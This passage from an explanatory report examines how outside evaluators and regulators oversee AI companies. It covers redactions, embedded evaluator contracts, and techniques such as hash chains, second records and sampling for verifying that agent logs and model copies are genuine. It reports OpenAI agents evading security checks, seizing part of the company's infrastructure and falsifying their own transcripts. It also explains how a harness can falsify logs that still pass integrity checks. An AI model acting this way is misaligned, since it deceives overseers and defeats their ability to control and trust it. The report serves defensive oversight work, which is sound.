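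Critics consider this a serious flaw, because the method would fail if the models were deliberately protecting each other. The investigators accept that they had no defence against that. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI, which is surely right.

Using another developer's model could have reduced the risk, but OpenAI might have objected to letting a competitor's system read its confidential logs. More time would also have helped. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and they never properly read the results of several searches they ran on the full set of transcripts. Some of those searches covered how the agents organised their teams and evaded security checks. A regulator's right to obtain logs is much less useful if it lacks the staff and time to study them.

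### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argue that these terms ruled out an independent inquiry. OpenAI chose the dates and decided which data to supply, and the investigators could only pursue questions it agreed to. It didn't give them access to the main model, so they couldn't test what would have changed its behaviour. It also didn't let them investigate what some critics regard as the most alarming event, the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some add that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without undergoing one. They want outside investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

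Part of this complaint is about OpenAI's redactions. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore see where the significant gaps are, but not whether the missing material would change their minds. The redacted information on training could help explain why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI says in its own report that cheating increased during the training that contributed to the incident. So the company could publish its interpretation of the training while limiting what the investigators said about it.

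OpenAI told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. It has good reason to keep its training methods from competitors. But a person familiar with earlier dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that outsiders can need some of the information a company regards as a trade secret to judge a model's risk.

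The investigators defend their findings and the arrangement. They say OpenAI answered their questions openly, supplied more data when they asked, and set an excellent precedent by bringing them in early. The record supports much of this. OpenAI invited them back after its own calculation confirmed that the data were incomplete, though it didn't have to. It also let them publish unflattering findings, such as the falsified transcripts.

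The investigators also acknowledge in a footnote that they felt pressure, because METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies and they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but say they still stand by their substantive claims.

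There is no good reason to doubt that last statement, but readers can't measure how much the pressure affected the report. The investigators sent OpenAI six versions between 1 and 21 August, and outsiders can't compare them with the published text. If the investigators were influenced by fear of losing access, they probably softened a sentence or moved a finding to a less prominent place rather than made a false claim.

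The auditors in Gujarat faced similar pressure from the plants that paid them. The investigators had no fee at stake, but they and every other research group could lose the next invitation. A regulator with the power to demand the logs would have less to fear, though the New York Fed's caution with Goldman Sachs suggests it might still feel some pressure.

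## What happens when outside evaluators work inside an AI company?

Embedded evaluators stay at a company for weeks or months and can look for problems before an incident. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach arrived at OpenAI after the attack and had only six days there. Embedding is a recent practice. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said it had no formal agreements guaranteeing access. By October 2026, six METR staff had offices and company laptops at Anthropic.

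### The pilot at four companies

METR studied whether the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

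METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It tested the models and also used the results of an exercise at Anthropic in which an embedded team had tried to defeat the company's systems for monitoring agents.

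In a report published in May, METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to detect or shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's warning was a good one, although the attack only partly fits its definition of a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started those agents itself.

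METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public details METR could use. No company could approve or block the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But a company could leave the pilot before approving its details, and METR wouldn't tell anyone. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part and dropped out.

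METR acknowledges other compromises. It told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it rarely contested redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, because it needs good relationships with all of them. A regulator would want those comparisons to decide which company to inspect first.

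### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's next study examined one company, Anthropic, in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether Anthropic was developing AI faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, regulators and safety researchers have less time to prepare for it.

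Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR's evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, and how much code employees and AI agents were producing. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

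According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to run them. It could examine sample test questions and marking guides, but relied on scores that Anthropic produced. If Anthropic had made a mistake in testing an older model, METR might not have noticed.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

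The interval understates how uncertain the figure is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

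METR weighed the scores together with the interviews and other evidence. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Access to unreleased models mattered here. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. But progress at Anthropic was relatively slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase.

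METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress had doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as weak evidence. An engineer who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

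METR found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would seriously slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months. However, METR's view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic shared more detailed information, so a few more weeks of access might have changed it again.

### What Anthropic had told the public

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. METR could compare this claim with a private version of the report.

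According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using other figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement was therefore accurate by Anthropic's best estimate, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below two. METR said "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

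Anthropic has also set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

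METR had also found a mistake in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about AI's effect on their research, and METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One wrong answer can matter in a small survey, and METR also recommended a larger sample. A reader with only Anthropic's summary would have struggled to find the error.

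These reviews are good evidence that evaluators with inside access can correct a company's account of events. But they also depended on Anthropic being willing to share material that made its public reports look worse.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It also removed the detailed description of the data METR saw. METR was able to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

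Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

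The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable. If faster AI development is dangerous, a safety report shouldn't include details that would help other companies speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell why it removed a given passage.

Readers can examine METR's analysis of the test scores, but they can't check what is driving the acceleration, why METR attributes about 80 percent of it to AI, or whether the data support its view that no serious limits are close. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but outside experts can't see it. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

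It is also hard to guess which way the redactions might mislead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and rapid progress may attract investors. It may also worry regulators, so the company had reasons both to overstate its progress and to understate it.

The government could still obtain evidence that is redacted from a public report. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, so that officials could read all 100 pages without helping competitors.

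### Anthropic's three levels of access

McCandlish said METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and wrote in an essay that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", watch models develop during training, and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic had not yet settled the details.

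CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic set out in October. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.

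METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Its publication rights are similar to those of second-level evaluators, and its six staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to stationing examiners inside large banks.

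Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can redact only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (the design of the network). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better than those of the November study, in which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. They may still leave room for argument if, for example, an evaluator finds that a new architecture hides more of a model's reasoning from human monitors. Anthropic could regard the explanation as a protected detail even if METR considered it the main finding.

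An assessment of something embarrassing to Anthropic would test the new terms better than a general review. The obvious candidate is the security tests in which Anthropic's models hacked three organisations. METR's right to publish on incidents should cover them, and readers could then see how much Anthropic removed from the assessment.

### OpenAI's narrower contracts

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

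| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results | One training run; a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement |
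| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The contracts give evaluators some records that the Hugging Face investigators lacked. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. It can read transcripts from training and testing and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It can also produce new evidence by running model checkpoints from the training run it is studying. The earlier investigators could not run the main model at all.

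Apollo will first examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour. It will then examine whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to supply training data, checkpoints, and records of the changes it made during training.

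Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says her team ignored a warning because a release was due. If Apollo finds the warning and the team's messages about it, it can publish what she said. If the team discussed the warning only in person, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to give it, Apollo can report that.

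Some such check is sensible, because an employee may be mistaken or have heard the story second-hand. But when an interview is the only way to establish what staff knew, the rule lets OpenAI decide whether readers learn it.

Critics say the contracts fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluators have no access to Slack and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

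OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than METR had proposed. It says it designed the process with the evaluators' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only the first phase. Mowshowitz also considers the four groups credible and their projects worthwhile. The present limits will look like caution about a new arrangement if OpenAI widens the access in 2027, but the critics will have been right if it signs the same terms again.

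### Who controls the findings, and who pays?

The companies' public promises were more generous than their first offers. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly changed direction, and a week later Anthropic announced METR's terms.

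Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Both companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring simultaneous work might protect secrets but limit useful comparisons, since an evaluator who has seen how two companies monitor their agents is more likely to recognise that one of them is doing it badly. Having employees watch would also make engineers much less likely to answer evaluators' questions candidly.

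On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". More than 200 people later signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three minimum conditions from the letter. Developers of the most advanced AI should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators should have no other significant business with those developers, and no payment or other reward should depend on the findings. The letter also calls for broad access, independent control of the findings and protection from retaliation.

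Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the same day. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. This need not break the letter's rule on payment if the money does not depend on what Faculty finds. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic has said that in the long term the money should come from government or a pooled fund, which would be closer to the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat.

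METR pays for its own embedded work and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it does accept free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could make an evaluator lenient, but METR has at least publicly criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's risk report understated the acceleration.

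Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Still, a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites suggests that Goodfire values its independence. According to the report, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

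Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to send its specific concerns to the researchers in writing.

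OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had confirmed that all three fired safety researchers mishandled sensitive information, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes it as describing a "significant breach of trust". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

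Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. A company must be able to dismiss employees who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details in public. But an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the easiest way to protect her job is to say less.

In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the firings had frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The contracts it announced in November let it choose which staff Apollo can speak to, so they are unlikely to reassure anyone who saw the firings as a warning.

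### What embedded evaluators can't do

Even the best of these arrangements doesn't let an evaluator force a company to comply with its requests. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests during the November study because it considered the information too sensitive. METR could report the refusals, but it couldn't go to court or ask for a fine. Public criticism puts some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, though probably less when the company can say that secrecy is a safety measure.

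Evaluators also have no legal right to stay. Apollo's work at OpenAI ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, and both will need OpenAI's agreement to return. A nuclear plant can't send its resident inspectors away because it disliked their last report. An AI company would get some bad publicity for ending an agreement early, but it could simply let one expire.

Evaluators also have no duty to act on what they find. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down, and people can hold it responsible for failing to do so when it should have. METR can publish a warning, but nobody outside the company has to respond to it. When METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, it was up to Anthropic to decide what to do next. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

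Companies can voluntarily give evaluators access before regulators have a legal right to demand it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their best internal models months before the European Commission could demand similar access. Voluntary access is therefore useful while governments build their own expertise, but it is least dependable when a company has discovered something serious enough that it wants the evaluators to leave.

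## How can a regulator tell that logs and model copies are complete and genuine?

Embedded evaluators and regulators who demand a company's files both mostly read records that the company's own systems produced. Before relying on these records, a regulator needs to know whether the systems recorded an event at all, whether the company kept the record, whether anyone changed it, and whether the company handed it over.

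A log can be missing or false for several separate reasons. When Tarrant's robotaxi hit the cyclist, the event data recorder stored nothing because the impact was too light. Tarrant could also have deleted the sensor log a month later to save space, edited it, or left it out of the files it sent. The regulator would lack the true record in every case, but a system that prevents editing would not help if the recorder had stored nothing.

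### How a hash chain exposes changes

Researchers' best tools are those for detecting changes. Most of these tools use a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

An append-only log lets software add entries at the end but not change or remove earlier ones. A hash chain lets an outsider check whether anyone has changed or removed earlier entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design for AI agents in which each entry contains its number, its contents and the hash of the previous entry, and the software calculates a new hash from all three.

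Suppose Tarrant's car had used this method on the night of the crash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyclist detected | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Cyclist lost | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Brakes applied | b940 | 2fa8 |

A week later, someone at Tarrant changes entry 2 to "Cyclist tracked". Its hash becomes 51d3, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, b940, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find a broken link. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain.

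However, an engineer with full control of the log could make all the links match again by putting 51d3 into entry 3 and calculating a new hash for that entry, say 90c7. He could also delete entry 3 without breaking a link, because no later entry refers to it.

To catch him, the regulator needs a copy of the latest hash from the original log, 2fa8. If Tarrant deposited that hash with the regulator on the night of the crash, the regulator can recalculate the chain, get 90c7 instead of 2fa8, and know that someone has changed the log. Depositing the hash reveals almost nothing, since nobody can work out the log's contents from it.

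An outside party has to hold this copy because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, people still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the append-only log itself. A deposit protects only the entries written before it. If Tarrant deposits a hash every midnight and the crash happens at 9 p.m., someone has three hours to rewrite that day's entries before the next deposit.

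Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine the hashes of many events into one and post it on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party can secretly rewrite. This costs about $2.30 for 100,000 events. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. A regulator could instead receive the hashes directly, or use an independent timestamping service in case the company later disputes the regulator's copy.

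The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to the computer scientists Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when a document existed. *Right to History* (2026) gives the example of Certificate Transparency, whose public logs now cover billions of the certificates that identify genuine websites. It also cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed only three kilobytes of proof, so the size of an AI developer's logs is unlikely to be an obstacle.

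### What a hash chain can't reveal

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and usually writes its log. They gave the harness a hash chain and made it falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's check.

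Software can also omit log entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and there was no sign of the gaps in the records.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a regulator can't establish that a log is complete by examining the log alone. For example, a log might list two emails that an agent sent with a manager's approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log would be identical in both cases, and its signatures and hash chains would verify, so the regulator couldn't use it to establish that every email had approval.

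The regulator therefore needs a record from another source. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have failed to log the fourth, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The researchers would look for more evidence before calling it a violation.

In another example, the company loses an hour of approval records while moving data. Zhao and colleagues treat the loss as a failure of record-keeping, not as proof that nobody approved the email. That is fair, but a regulator would still need to penalise serious losses. Otherwise, a company might be better off losing a damaging log than producing it.

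Dai and colleagues built a second record for AI agents, which stored the messages between the harness and the model, and the programs and files that the agent used. In a test with rules fixed in advance, they compared this record with the harness's own and found 64 of 66 alterations, without wrongly flagging any of 84 unaltered records. Readers who had only the harness's record did much worse on a similar set. The best AI model detected 49 percent of the alterations, and a human panel detected 37 percent. Another model detected 85 percent but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the genuine records.

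The tasks in these tests took no more than seven minutes. The method works only if the party that keeps the second record is honest. When a company uses another developer's model, that developer's own copy of the messages can serve as a check. Dai and colleagues compared 708 such copies with their second record, and all matched exactly. A developer that runs its own model internally may control both records, so the regulator would need outside evidence, such as logs from a cloud provider or from the victim of an attack. The agents must also be unable to alter the second record, since agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts.

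Records that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote them are still rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for AI agents and found none that kept such a record.

### Was the record kept, and did the company hand it over?

Companies can't keep all their data forever, and routine deletion need not be suspicious. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, would let a provider delete the data needed for a check if no user had requested one within a set period. This saves storage, but it works only if users notice problems in time. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell the Australian government about the access to its Medicare portal. A sensible retention period has to be long enough both to discover an incident and to investigate it.

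Numbered entries and deposited hashes help a regulator distinguish a deleted record from one that never existed. If a regulator knows that a log had 48,210 entries on the day of an incident and the company supplies 31,000, the regulator can ask for the rest. If the regulator doesn't know the original count, the company could renumber the smaller set and present it as complete.

The method of Bindschaedler and colleagues also lets a company prove that a single entry belongs to the original log without revealing the others. This proves that the entry is genuine, but the company may still have left out a more important one. OpenAI's first batches of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack left out most of the activity.

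### Checking a random sample

A regulator can also look for widespread alterations by checking logs at random. Suppose Tarrant hands over the logs of 40,000 trips and has altered 800 of them, or 2 percent. The regulator picks 150 at random and compares each with video from another source.

Each log picked has a 98 percent chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 150 are unaltered is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 percent. The regulator therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered log. This would hardly change if Tarrant had handed over four million logs, because the result depends on how many logs the regulator checks and what share are altered.

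Finding 40 altered logs among the 40,000 would be much harder. A sample of 150 would have only a 14 percent chance of including at least one, and the regulator would need to check about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. If it checks 150 and finds nothing wrong, it can conclude that the rate of alteration is probably below 2 percent, but not that it is zero.

These figures assume that the checker recognises every altered log. If the checker notices only half of them, as the best AI reader did in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the chance of catching at least one in the original example falls from 95 to 78 percent. The regulator should also choose the logs after Tarrant has deposited the hashes, so that Tarrant can't correct the chosen logs before handing them over.

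Random checks are a poor way to find a single edited file, so the regulator should examine the files on any fatal crash directly. Checking the logs on Tarrant's list also can't reveal a record that Tarrant left off it, even if the regulator checks all 40,000.

### Estimating how many records are missing

To find missing records, auditors take events from outside evidence and look for each one in the company's files. In a second invented example, Tarrant lists 80 crashes for the year. The regulator finds 50 crashes involving Tarrant's cars in police reports, hospital records and insurance claims, and 40 of them are also on Tarrant's list.

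Tarrant therefore listed 40 of the 50 crashes that outsiders knew about, or 80 percent. If it listed the same share of all its crashes, the 80 on its list are 80 percent of the total, which must be 100. The general method is to multiply the sizes of the two lists and divide by the number of crashes on both, which here gives 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100. The two lists contain 90 different crashes, so about ten are missing from both. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 90 to 110 through chance alone.

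This method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a crash on the outsiders' list is no more likely to be on Tarrant's than any other crash. The assumption often fails because a serious crash is more likely both to trigger the car's sensors and to bring the police. Companies also learn of crashes from news stories and lawsuits. The lists then overlap too much, so the estimate is too low.

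The table uses the same two lists but supposes that Tarrant really had 125 crashes.

| | Serious crashes | Minor crashes | All crashes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 60 | 65 | 125 |
| On Tarrant's list | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| On the outsiders' list | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| On both lists | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Estimate | 60 | 65 | 100 |

The regulator gets the right total if it estimates serious and minor crashes separately and adds the results. If it combines them in a single estimate, the total is 25 crashes too low. In practice, an estimate based on only four matching minor crashes would be very uncertain.

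The estimate can also be too high if the police mostly hear about crashes in the city centre while Tarrant's data links work best elsewhere, because the lists then overlap too little. Clerical mistakes have the same effect. If wrong vehicle numbers hid five of the 40 matches, the estimate would rise to 114.

A fault in detecting crashes, like the one Tesla reported to NHTSA, would shorten the company's list. But it would not bias the estimate as long as it missed crashes on the outsiders' list at the same rate as other crashes. The method is of little use for an AI model that misbehaves only inside the company, because outsiders may have no list to compare with the company's.

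### Which model did the developer test?

A regulator can also use a hash to identify a model checkpoint. If a developer deposits the checkpoint's hash when it tests the model in March, the regulator can compare it with the hash of the copy it receives in August. If the two match, the regulator has the same file. If they differ, someone may have changed the parameters or only the way the file stores them, and the hashes don't show which. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a similar technique to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then switching to another.

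A matching hash doesn't prove that customers used the audited model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running both the safety tests and the public service inside a protected part of a processor. The processor would sign a statement listing the hashes of the model and code it had loaded, so users could check that they were talking to the audited model. Users would still have to trust the processor's maker.

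The parameters are also only part of the product. A developer can change how a model behaves by rewriting its instructions or switching off a filter, without changing the checkpoint's hash. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes that developers publish separate hashes for the code that runs the model, the settings that control how it chooses words, and any filters or steering. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also includes the prompt and the scoring rules, and has an independent verifier compare them with a public list of approved versions.

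*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model, instructions and settings were live that day, and who had approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and several software tools. A regulator might therefore receive a genuine copy of the model and still be unable to reconstruct the system the customer used.

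### What re-running a test can confirm

A regulator who runs the same prompt twice on the right copy of a model may still get different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even with random word choice turned off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends partly on how many other requests they are processing. A tiny difference in rounding can lead the model to choose a different word, which then changes the rest of the answer.

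The regulator should compare results over many attempts. Suppose a developer reports that its model helped with five of 500 harmful requests. If the regulator repeats the test and the model helps with ten, the difference could easily be chance. If it helps with 60, either the developer's figure was wrong or the tests differed in some important way.

The regulator needs the original instructions, tools, safeguards, settings and scoring rules to rule out a difference between the original test and the repeat. OpenAI says a model can be far less likely to break into other systems when it runs with the company's product instructions and software. Tests of agents are even harder to repeat, because websites change and agents can influence each other. An agent re-running an ExploitGym exercise alone might never do what hundreds of agents did together in July.

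Karvonen and colleagues have also developed a way to check whether a model produced a given text. The verifier gives the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model, with the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), and compares each recorded token with the one the copy would have chosen. The copy chooses each token based on the recorded text before it, so small differences don't build up.

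More than 98 percent of the tokens matched when the provider had run the model correctly. The method could also identify a heavily compressed version of the model from 300 tokens. In principle, it should also expose passages inserted into a transcript later. But the researchers were looking for faulty or substituted models, not edited evidence, and their models were much smaller than today's most advanced ones. The method also can't authenticate replies from websites and tools, because the model didn't write them.

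A regulator that doesn't have the model could ask for a mathematical proof that the developer ran it correctly, but such proofs still take far too long to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

### Reading more than anyone has time for

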